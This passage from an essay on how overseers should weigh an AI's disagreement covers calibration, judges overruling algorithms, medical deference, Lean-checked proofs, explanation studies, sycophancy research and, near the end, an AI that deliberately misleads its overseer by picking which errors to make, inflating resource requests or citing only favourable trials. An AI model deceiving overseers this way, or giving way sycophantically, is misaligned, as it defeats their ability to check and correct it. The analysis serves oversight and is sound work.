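To see why, suppose an expert can buy used machines for you at $100 each, and will buy any machine that the expert values at $100 or more. You should be happy with this arrangement only if you expect those machines to be worth at least $100 on average. Dorst and colleagues also prove that you totally trust someone exactly when you expect their estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. (Their proofs assume a finite number of possibilities.)

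Total trust doesn't require you to copy the expert's probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, you think two possibilities are equally likely. If the first is true, the expert gives it a probability of 0.9. If the second is true, the expert gives the second 0.8 and the first only 0.2. So when you learn that the expert gives the first possibility 0.9, you should be certain of it rather than adopt the 0.9. You would gladly let the expert bet for you, even though your probabilities differ.

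In another example, the expert always gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever possibility is false. You could find the truth by reversing this expert's opinion, but you wouldn't want the expert to bet for you. An overseer can likewise learn a lot from an AI system without having good reason to defer to it.

Most deference is limited to certain subjects. As Dorst and colleagues point out, you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Their local version of total trust applies the formula only to quantities that depend on the answer to a particular question. For a yes-or-no question, this means that if you learn the expert's probability is at least t, yours should be at least t, and if you learn it is at most t, yours should be at most t.

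Suppose a rater has these (invented) results for an AI fact-checker on 100 sentences, and no other evidence about which ones are inaccurate:

| AI's probability that a sentence is inaccurate | Number of sentences | Number actually inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 29 (97%) |
| 60% | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| 10% | 50 | 3 (6%) |

Of the sentences that the AI gave a 60% or higher chance of being inaccurate, 80% were inaccurate. Of those it gave a 60% or lower chance, 20% were. The conditions for total trust also hold at every other threshold, so if the overseer expects similar results in future, she can totally trust the AI about whether sentences are inaccurate without having to trust it about whether they are interesting.

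Now suppose that cutting an accurate sentence counts as one point of harm and leaving in an inaccurate one counts as four. She should then cut any sentence that is more than 20% likely to be inaccurate. Without the AI, she knows only that 43% of the sentences are inaccurate, so she would cut every sentence, including 57 accurate ones, for 57 points of harm. If she used the AI's probabilities, she would cut 50 sentences, 10 of them accurate, and leave in 3 inaccurate ones, for 22 points.

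But she can do better still by correcting the AI's probabilities. When it gives 60%, she should be 55% confident, and that difference would matter in some decisions. Total trust compares the AI's opinion with the one she would have without it, but an overseer who can see the AI's answer can also use it to update her own opinion. Handing over the decision entirely makes most sense when she can't review each case, for example because there are thousands a day.

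### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a famous example of a fact that should override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so you should ignore its prediction.

In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared formulas with clinicians' informal judgement. The formula did at least as well in every one, even though the clinicians had extra information in several. Meehl wasn't recommending that experts overrule formulas whenever they had a hunch.

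Few facts are as decisive as a broken leg. A new fact makes a 90% prediction more likely wrong than right only if that fact is more than nine times as likely when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. If the man looked tired at lunch, and he is twice as likely to look tired when he is going to stay at home, the chance that he will go falls only to about 82%.

The AI's error rate also limits how often an overseer can be right to overrule it. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and she overrules it on 20% of them. Out of 1,000 questions, she overrules it 200 times, but it is wrong only 50 times. So at least 150 of her 200 overrides are mistakes, however convincing each one seemed.

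The best evidence on how people use such facts comes from courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicts whether each defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime, but the judges have information the algorithm lacks, and they often overrule it.

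Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by relying on the court assigning defendants to judges more or less at random, and on some judges releasing more people than others. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look worse just for being lenient. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better.

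The two groups overruled the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges seem to have done better because they used the extra information differently, though the researchers describe their evidence on this as suggestive. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though a judge can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case, however vivid it is.

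Preemption would have improved most of these judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse. A judge couldn't easily have told which group she was in, because the two groups had similar years of experience. To find out, she would have needed a record of how her own overrides turned out.

An overseer can often give a modern AI system a missing fact and get a new answer, which she couldn't do with Meehl's formula. If the answer barely changes, either the system has misjudged the fact or she has overrated the fact's importance. The system's past performance with similar facts would help her decide which is more likely.

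### Four positions in medicine

In medicine, the debate is mostly about what a doctor should do when an AI disagrees with her. Pozzi and colleagues describe three existing positions and then defend their own.

The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor has an epistemic obligation to bring her verdict into line with that of a superior AI. They have some reservations, because they think this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. They also allow that a doctor's practical know-how can sometimes excuse her from following the AI, but she must justify departing from its verdict.

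Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm who classify a skin lesion differently and are about equally confident. They think deferring would be reasonable, since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. This is a good argument if those experts made different mistakes, which would tend to cancel out. If they shared a mistake, the algorithm has probably learned it too.

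Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how well medical AI performs, and that arguments for deference leave out what doctors know from experience but find hard to put into words. The first objection is stronger for some systems than for others, and it will weaken as systems improve. The second can be tested. If a doctor's gut feeling contains information that the AI lacks, the AI should be right less often when that feeling contradicts it.

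Official guidance tends to stress the doctor's power to overrule the AI. The World Health Organization wants clinicians to be able to override AI decisions, and the American Medical Association wants nearly all medical decisions to involve a human who can do so. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such guidance doesn't explain when overruling is justified, so a doctor could reject a reliable output because she dislikes algorithms. Like the EU's AI Act, the guidance covers what doctors can do without addressing what they should believe.

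Kempt and Nagel propose that when an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts a doctor's initial diagnosis, another doctor should look at the case. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and an AI cannot.

How much the second doctor's opinion helps depends partly on whether the two doctors make the same mistakes. Suppose the first doctor and the AI are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no diagnosis, with independent errors. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If the second doctor is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of both, then whichever side she backs has an 80% chance of being right. But suppose she is right in 85% of the cases the first doctor gets right and only 60% of those the first doctor gets wrong. If she backs the first doctor, the chance that they are right is only 68%. If she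 backs the AI, the chance that it is right is still 80%, because she shares many of the first doctor's mistakes and so is unlikely to disagree when the first doctor is right.

Pozzi and colleagues have other doubts about second opinions. A patient with a clot in the lung may need treatment before another doctor is free, and the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. The proposal also gives the first doctor no reason to check cases in which she and the AI agree but are both wrong.

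They themselves hold that the right response depends on the kind of disagreement, so no single protocol could suit every case. They also reject the idea that either side has the authority to end the inquiry. The doctor might, for instance, conclude that the patient has the disease but at an earlier stage than the AI reported.

Identifying the disagreement is a sensible first step, but it helps the doctor less if she and the AI still read the same scan differently after every check. Knowing that disagreement can be valuable doesn't tell her how much weight to give each reading, so she has to rely on their track records.

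### What accuracy can't settle

Dr Parker's disagreement with PE-TER is different, because it may be about what matters to the patient. Suppose they agree on the risks of each option (these figures are invented):

| Treatment | Chance of another serious clot | Chance of a serious bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose of blood thinners | 1% | 5% |
| Short course | 2% | 3% |
| No drug, with close monitoring | 4% | 1% |

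The best choice depends on how bad the patient thinks a clot would be compared with a bleed. If they think a clot would be 1.5 times as bad, the short course is best, with an expected harm of 6, compared with 6.5 (1.5 × 1 + 5) for the full dose and 7 for no drug. The full dose is best if they think a clot would be more than twice as bad as a bleed, and no drug is best if they think it would be less bad. Even perfect risk estimates from PE-TER would not include the patient's view of how bad each outcome would be.

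A record of successful recommendations wouldn't settle the matter either, because someone had to decide what counted as success. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is easier to assess for a diagnosis than for a treatment recommendation. If PE-TER's developers scored it by how many patients avoided another clot, it could have an excellent record and still recommend the wrong treatment for someone who fears bleeding more than another clot.

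Dr Parker could therefore replace her own probabilities entirely with PE-TER's and still reject its recommendation. This fits Dorst and colleagues' account, in which you use someone else's probabilities to pursue your own goals, except that here the goals should be the patient's. It also answers part of Bjerring and Busch's worry, since a doctor can defer to an AI about the risks without letting it decide which risks a patient should take.

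Neither PE-TER's scoring nor Dr Parker's own values settle the choice. She may be especially wary of bleeding because of what happened to an earlier patient, and this patient may not share her caution. If the patient is unconscious, what they would have chosen is a factual question, on which Dr Parker might reasonably defer to a close relative, or even to an AI system with a good record of predicting such choices.

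## How much should the AI's reasons count beyond its verdict?

An AI system that contradicts its overseer can usually explain why. A fact-checker can quote the web page it relied on, and a chatbot can argue its case at any length. The verdict alone deserves some weight, depending on how often the AI has been right in similar disagreements. The AI's reasons deserve extra weight only if the overseer is more likely to see reasons this good when the verdict is right than when it is wrong. She can easily establish this if she can check the reasons completely. If she can't, the answer depends on how well the AI can argue for a wrong verdict.

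### A proof that a machine can check

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. Aaronson was sceptical because he had seen no strong argument for 2 or for anything higher. OpenAI's proof that the exponent is 9/4 is 111 pages long. Maier explains that it assumes some method beats 9/4, then uses that method to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly until the network is smaller than another theorem allows. Few people could judge this argument by reading it.

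Mathematicians can be sure of the exponent without reading the argument, because OpenAI also released a proof of it in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A program called a kernel checks the proof and accepts a step only if the rules allow it. The check is the same whether the author is a famous professor, a student or a language model that often guesses. Kelly's lone mathematician, whose colleagues kept rejecting a sound proof, could have used a kernel to show that it was correct.

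In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepted it is still "basically an appeal to authority". That is true, but the authority is now a checking program that other people can test, instead of the proof's author. Such tests matter because Lean has had at least one bug that put its soundness in doubt. One safeguard is a second checker with different code. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding the Lean proof and running it through two checkers, one written in C++ and one in Rust. Both accepted it, so a false proof could have passed only if both programs had missed the same error.

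Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is evidence against it. He is again trusting the author, based on a record of results that Lean has confirmed. This is sensible for a new paper that no one has checked yet. But the record is worse for papers without Lean proofs, three of which OpenAI has withdrawn because of a sign error.

### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

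A kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it doesn't check whether that statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers. A careless version in Lean might cover all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would pass.

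An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, introduced one on purpose. Goldbach's famously hard conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis's version replaced exact equality with a subtraction. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 counts as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and every larger even number. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it does establish the statement in the file.

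The Lean statement for matrix multiplication is short enough to read. According to Maier, it defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one step, and requires the output to equal the product of the two matrices exactly. The exponent describes the slowest growth in the number of steps that such programs can achieve. OpenAI's paper also allows division, which the Lean version leaves out. This hardly matters for the exponent, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change it over infinite number systems. But the paper also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions for matrices of size n, which the Lean proof doesn't cover. A reader should therefore be surer of the exponent than of that minimum.

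Some statements are much harder to check. Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most difficult definitions. Xena also reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

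To see how much the formal statement matters, suppose a mathematician is 95% confident that the exponent is 2, so her odds that it is higher are 1:19. An AI says it is higher but gives no proof, and she thinks the AI is ten times as likely to say this if it is true than if it is false. Her odds rise to 10:19, a credence of 0.34. Suppose she instead sees a proof file that Lean has accepted, but she hasn't read the formal statement. She might think such a file is 100 times as likely if the exponent is higher, which would raise her credence to 0.84. Once she has read the statement and found it correct, that ratio might be 10,000, and her credence should be above 0.99 even if she hasn't read any of the proof.

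The explanation that comes with a formal proof may be wrong even if the formal statement is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved. But someone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be reading a different argument from the one Lean checked, and that argument could contain errors.

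### Reasons that she can only partly check

Few disputes outside mathematics have a proof that a machine can check, but an overseer can often check some of an AI's reasons. Suppose the AI gives a ten-step argument, and whenever its conclusion is wrong, exactly one step is false. If the overseer checks three steps at random and finds no error, she has only weak evidence for the conclusion, because a bad argument would pass this check 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If she finds no error in nine steps, the ratio rises to 10, and if she finds none in all ten, the matter is settled. She can do better by starting with the steps she finds most doubtful, though the AI's mistakes may not be where she expects them.

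*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld think this is why so many experiments have found little benefit from explanations, since most tasks don't allow easy verification however the AI explains its answer. If an AI claims that a contract forbids subletting and cites the clause, the overseer can look it up in a minute. If it predicts that a borrower will default and lists the borrower's age, income and debts, she can confirm every item and still not know whether the prediction is right.

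### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In many early experiments, an AI's explanations seemed to help people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people, and that they would have done even better by always accepting its answer. They ran new experiments with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

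On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced it were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. In general they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. (There was an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw one kind of explanation did somewhat better than those who saw only its confidence.)

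The LSAT explanations show why this can happen. No AI available at the time could write good ones, so one of the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for each answer, right or wrong, in the same tone. If every answer has a plausible argument, a plausible argument for the AI's answer is no evidence that that answer is correct.

An explanation can also improve people's accuracy without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its explanations make people five percentage points more likely to accept any answer. They gain four points from the right answers and lose one from the wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by three points. If the AI were right half the time, their accuracy would not change.

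Something like this seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people recognise good advice.

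More persuasive writing doesn't seem to help either. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations made people noticeably more accurate. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation, but the increase seems to have been at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations mostly slowed people down, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

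The best recent evidence that explanations can help comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that exactly 60% were right:

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
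| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as good explanations should help them do. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors.

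Cohen and colleagues did not find this benefit with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing part of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. Fok and Weld's theory would explain the difference. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is in a short passage, so a reader can check each sentence of the explanation against the text. It is harder to check a paragraph about shapes against the shapes.

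If verification is what matters, links to sources should help more than arguments. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. But *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people in such studies look at the sources.

### Arguments that she can't refute

An overseer will sometimes read an AI's argument against her view, find nothing wrong with it, and have no way to check it. Two studies that Marusich and colleagues cite show that an argument's being convincing may be only weak evidence that it is right. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A year later, Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation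 more often than honest ones did. An honest but mistaken AI can also write a fluent argument for its mistake.

It can therefore be rational not to be moved by an argument that you can't refute. The better an AI is at making any claim sound plausible, the less its persuasiveness should count. Suppose that after taking the AI's verdict into account, the overseer has a credence of 0.4 that it is right. She then finds its argument convincing. If the AI can convince her of 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.125, and her credence should rise to 0.43. A less persuasive AI might convince her of 60% of true claims but only 5% of false ones. The ratio would then be 12, and finding the argument just as convincing should raise her credence to 0.89.

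Scott Alexander defends a similar attitude in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). Alexander describes reading unorthodox histories of the ancient world and finding them convincing, then finding the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Someone in that position has learned that their sense of being convinced is unreliable about ancient history, and does better to stick with what most experts think.

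Under this policy, the overseer also rejects correct arguments. Suppose an AI gives her 100 arguments against her views that she can't fault, and 30 of them have true conclusions. If she ignores them all, she will be wrong 30 times, which is better than being wrong 70 times by accepting them all. But if a new version of the AI is right in 80 out of 100 such arguments, the same policy will make her wrong 80 times instead of 20. She may not notice the change, because an argument she can't fault feels much the same whether or not it is sound. Someone whose original opinion was foolish could also follow the policy just as comfortably.

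Even if the overseer ignores the AI's argument, she should still give weight to its verdict. If the AI has been right in 70% of similar disagreements, she should be about 70% confident in its answer even when its argument doesn't convince her. To find out whether its arguments deserve any weight beyond that, she can record whether each one convinced her before the dispute was resolved. Suppose there have been 100 disagreements, with the AI right in 70. If she was convinced in 63 of those 70 and also in 24 of the other 30, the AI was right 72% of the time when its argument convinced her, hardly more than the 70% overall. If she was convinced in only 6 of the other 30, it was right 91% of the time when it convinced her and 23% when it didn't, so she should take her reaction to its argument into account.

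When an AI can't prove its claim, she can also ask for a reason that she can check. The AI may be able to name a test that would come out differently if the claim were wrong, or point to the one figure in a report that decides the matter. She should usually give more weight to a short argument she can check than to a long, impressive one she can't.

### What conversation can achieve

An overseer and an AI might settle a dispute by giving each other their reasons. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 describes an ideal case, in which two people start with the same probabilities (a common prior), see different evidence and update by Bayes' rule. If their resulting credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

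An overseer and an AI can combine their evidence without describing it to each other. Suppose a doctor and an AI both start at even odds that a patient has an infection. The doctor's examination raises her odds to 4:1, while a separate blood test that only the AI sees lowers its odds to 1:2. When the AI reports its credence of 1/3, the doctor can work out that its evidence halved the odds, so she moves from 4:1 to 2:1. When she reports her new credence of 2/3, the AI can work out that her evidence multiplied the odds by four, so it moves to 2/3 too.

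Two people can agree on a credence without having used all their evidence. Suppose each sees a different one of two fair coin tosses, and the claim is that the coins match. Each has a credence of 0.5 whatever they saw, so they agree at once, and neither learns anything from the other's number. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have known whether the coins match. So it is worth exchanging reasons as well as verdicts.

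Aumann's assumptions don't fit an overseer and a language model, which have no common prior and can't do all the calculations an ideal Bayesian would. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these assumptions with a condition on the two sides' track records. Each day brings a new case. The AI gives a prediction between 0 and 1, the human replies with another, and they take turns until their predictions are within a small distance ε of each other. Then both learn the true outcome, y.

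The condition is called conversation calibration. For the AI, it means that in any given round k:

average of y, when the AI predicts v and the human has just predicted v′ = v

On the days when the human said 0.8 and the AI then replied 0.5, the outcome should be 1 half the time. The human's replies to the AI must meet the same condition. Ideal Bayesians with a correct common prior always meet this condition, but it requires much less than that. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately meets it.

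If both sides meet the condition over enough days, then on all but a share δ of the days they will agree to within ε after at most this many rounds:

1 / (ε²δ)

Real disagreement can't go on indefinitely, because every round of it makes the predictions more accurate. On the days when the human said 0.8 and the AI replied 0.5, the human's average squared error was 0.34 and the AI's was 0.25. The 0.09 improvement is the square of the 0.3 gap between their predictions. As long as their predictions differ by more than ε on more than a share δ of the days, each round must reduce the average squared error by more than ε²δ. That error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so disagreement this large can't last more than 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

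With both ε and δ at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, which is impractical for a doctor. That is the worst case, and many conversations should be much shorter. Collina and colleagues also prove a smaller limit, 1/(εδ), for conversations in which each side names only the action it thinks best, such as a treatment. These conversations end when each side considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own, and ε now measures how much worse that choice may be. With the same numbers, the limit is 100 rounds.

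The guarantee fails if either side is miscalibrated. A stubborn overseer who keeps repeating 0.8, although only 30% of such claims are true, may never reach agreement with a calibrated AI, because she undoes each correction it makes. An AI that defers too readily agrees too quickly. If it starts at the correct figure of 0.3 and immediately moves to her 0.8, they agree after one exchange, but the average squared error of its prediction rises from 0.21 to 0.46. Anyone who doesn't check the outcomes may mistake the quick agreement for success. Collina and colleagues assume that both sides learn the truth every day, but many overseers can't check the outcomes.

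Aran Nayebi (2025) proves in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that when many people and AI systems have to agree about many objectives, the amount they must communicate grows with the number of parties and objectives, even if they are all ideal reasoners. This matters little when one overseer and one AI disagree about a scan, but much more for any plan to get a whole society and its AI systems to agree on everything people value.

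### When the AI backs down

An overseer who tells an AI that it is wrong will sometimes get an apology and a new answer, and may then feel that she has won the argument. How much the retraction is worth depends on how often the AI gives way when it was right. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, and her credence in her own answer is 0.3. She objects without giving any reason. The table shows what her credence should be afterwards, for three invented AI systems:

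| How often the AI gives way when it is right | How often it gives way when it is wrong | Her credence if it gives way | Her credence if it holds firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 2% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The first system retracts what it said after almost any challenge, so she learns almost nothing from its retraction. She would learn just as little from challenging a system that never retracted anything.

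Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) measured how 14 language models responded to disagreement. Simulated users asked for facts, explanations or advice, then objected to the answer with statements such as "That's completely false" or "Your reasoning is flawed". The researchers collected 32,340 replies and used one of the 14 models, Llama 3.3 70B, to classify them.

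The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in about 2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, compared with 40% for a small DeepSeek model. More capable models were not consistently firmer. All of these models are now at least a generation old, so an overseer can't assume that these rates apply to the system she uses.

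She also needs to know how often the models retract their mistakes, and these figures can't show that. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a model that held firm on those questions was nearly always right to do so, and there were too few wrong answers to measure how often the models retract them. GPT-5.2's low figure might mean that it recognises when it is right, or that it would defend its answer whether or not it was correct.

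Alnasser and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues in which simply asking models "are you sure?" led them to reverse their answers about 46% of the time and reduced their accuracy by 17% on average. At least with those older models, an overseer who kept asking until she got a different answer would often have led the AI to abandon a correct one.

She also has to check whether the AI has changed its answer. The models in Alnasser and colleagues' study validated the user in 85% of replies and explicitly apologised in 33%, but they kept their original claim in 59% of the replies with an apology. An overseer who stops reading at "I apologise" may wrongly believe that the AI now agrees with her.

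An overseer can use questions whose answers she already knows to measure how often the AI gives way when it is right and when it is wrong. She could take 50 that it answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong, and object to all 100 in the same words. If she normally gives reasons when she objects, she should give plausible reasons in the test too, including bad reasons for objecting to correct answers. An AI that changes its mind only when her reasons are good is responding to the reasons. If it changes its mind either way and then repeats her argument, she shouldn't count its agreement as a second opinion.

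When users challenged the AI's advice about health, 57% of its replies referred them to an outside authority, often a doctor, instead of defending or retracting the advice. That may be good advice for a patient, but it doesn't help an overseer who is a doctor.

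## What if the AI may be trying to mislead?

The calculations so far treat an AI system's mistakes as accidents. But an AI with its own aims might choose when to be wrong. Those aims could come from a flaw in its training or from whoever set it up, such as a company that wants its chatbot to favour the company's products.

Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 changes to a bank's software and is right about 990 of them. Ten of the changes would let someone steal money. If the AI's ten errors are accidents, it probably gets all the dangerous changes right. If it chose its errors, they may be exactly those ten. Its accuracy is 99% in both cases, but its chance of being wrong about a dangerous change is 1% in the first case and 100% in the second.

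The overseer's other figures become unreliable too. A system that knows her weaknesses can place its errors where she tends to make the same mistakes, so her agreement confirms less than it seems to. Its claim to be 90% confident may be part of the deception, and it may repeat the same lie if she asks 50 times.

### What costless statements can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't. When their aims differ, the adviser can credibly reveal only a range in which the truth lies. The further apart their aims are, the less the decision-maker can learn from the adviser's statements.

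Suppose an AI knows how many hours of computer time a project needs, and every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The overseer wants to grant exactly that many hours, but the AI wants the project to have 10 more than it needs. If she grants whatever it requests, it will ask for 10 too many. If she subtracts 10, it will ask for 20 too many. Any larger deduction would lead it to inflate its request further, so she can't rely on any exact figure.

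The AI can still credibly tell her whether the project needs more or less than 30 hours. She would then grant the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65 hours. If the project needs 20 hours, the AI wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the project needs 35, the AI wants 45, which is closer to 65, so it does better by truthfully reporting "more than 30". An AI that wanted only 5 extra hours could credibly distinguish three ranges, while one that wanted 25 or more could not credibly convey anything.

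According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but its messages convey no information if their interests are directly opposed. Between these extremes, a conversation can help. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, show that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has information to share.

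A claim that the overseer can verify isn't cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one end of a continuum and models in which people can withhold information but can't lie at the other. A proof that Lean has accepted belongs at the no-lying end, since it is just as good if the AI that wrote it is dishonest. Outside mathematics, an AI can mislead an overseer with true statements by leaving others out. If a drug does nothing, about half of 20 small trials will still favour it slightly, and an AI could accurately cite only those. The overseer should therefore ask for all the trials. If the AI could easily supply them and doesn't, that counts against its claim.

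The decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model knows what the adviser wants, but an overseer usually has to estimate the probability that an AI has aims opposed to hers.

### How much a small suspicion matters

Suppose the overseer is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an honest AI would be right 95% of the time, with independent errors. A misleading AI knows the truth and always asserts the opposite. It therefore contradicts her whenever she is right, and agrees with her whenever she is wrong. Let h be her accuracy, a the honest AI's accuracy, and m the probability, before the dispute, that the AI is misleading. Then:

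P(AI right | they disagree) = (1 − m)a(1 − h) / [(1 − m)(a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)) + mh]

If m is zero, this is the earlier formula for independent errors. The extra term, mh, covers the cases in which she is right and the AI is lying to her.

| Chance beforehand that the AI is misleading | Chance it is right when it contradicts her | Chance it is misleading, given the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 0% |
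| 1% | 0.80 | 3% |
| 5% | 0.70 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 47% |

A 5% suspicion that the AI is misleading makes a noticeable difference because a misleading AI is much more likely to contradict the overseer. An honest AI would contradict her on 23% of questions and a misleading one on 80%, so a contradiction multiplies the odds that the AI is misleading by about 3.5.

Her answer and the AI's are equally likely to be right when m is about 16%. In general, the break-even point is m = 1 − h/a, at which the AI's accuracy, allowing for the chance that it is lying, equals hers. An overseer who is right only 60% of the time should side with the AI until m reaches 37%. This is uncomfortable because the overseers with the most to gain from trusting a system are also the least able to notice if it is deceiving them.

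The break-even point also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, but an AI that chooses its lies may choose harmful ones. Suppose accepting a lie would do ten times as much damage as an honest mistake by either the overseer or the AI. The overseer should then act on the AI's answer only if m is below about 2%. At 5%, her credence that the AI is right should still be 0.70, but she should keep to her own plan until someone has checked the AI's answer.

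An overseer who suspects that the AI is trying to mislead her should also be less reassured when it agrees with her. If the AI is certainly honest, an answer they both give has a 1.3% chance of being wrong. If the probability m that it is trying to mislead her is 5%, that chance doubles to 2.6%, because a misleading AI agrees with her only when she is wrong.

This model is too pessimistic in one respect. A system that always lied would be easy to rule out, since a single resolved dispute in which it was right would be enough. A competent deceiver would tell the truth nearly all the time and lie only when it mattered and the overseer was unlikely to find out. She could trust such a system on most questions as if it were honest, but its good record on those questions would be little evidence of its honesty on the rest.

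### What a clean record is worth

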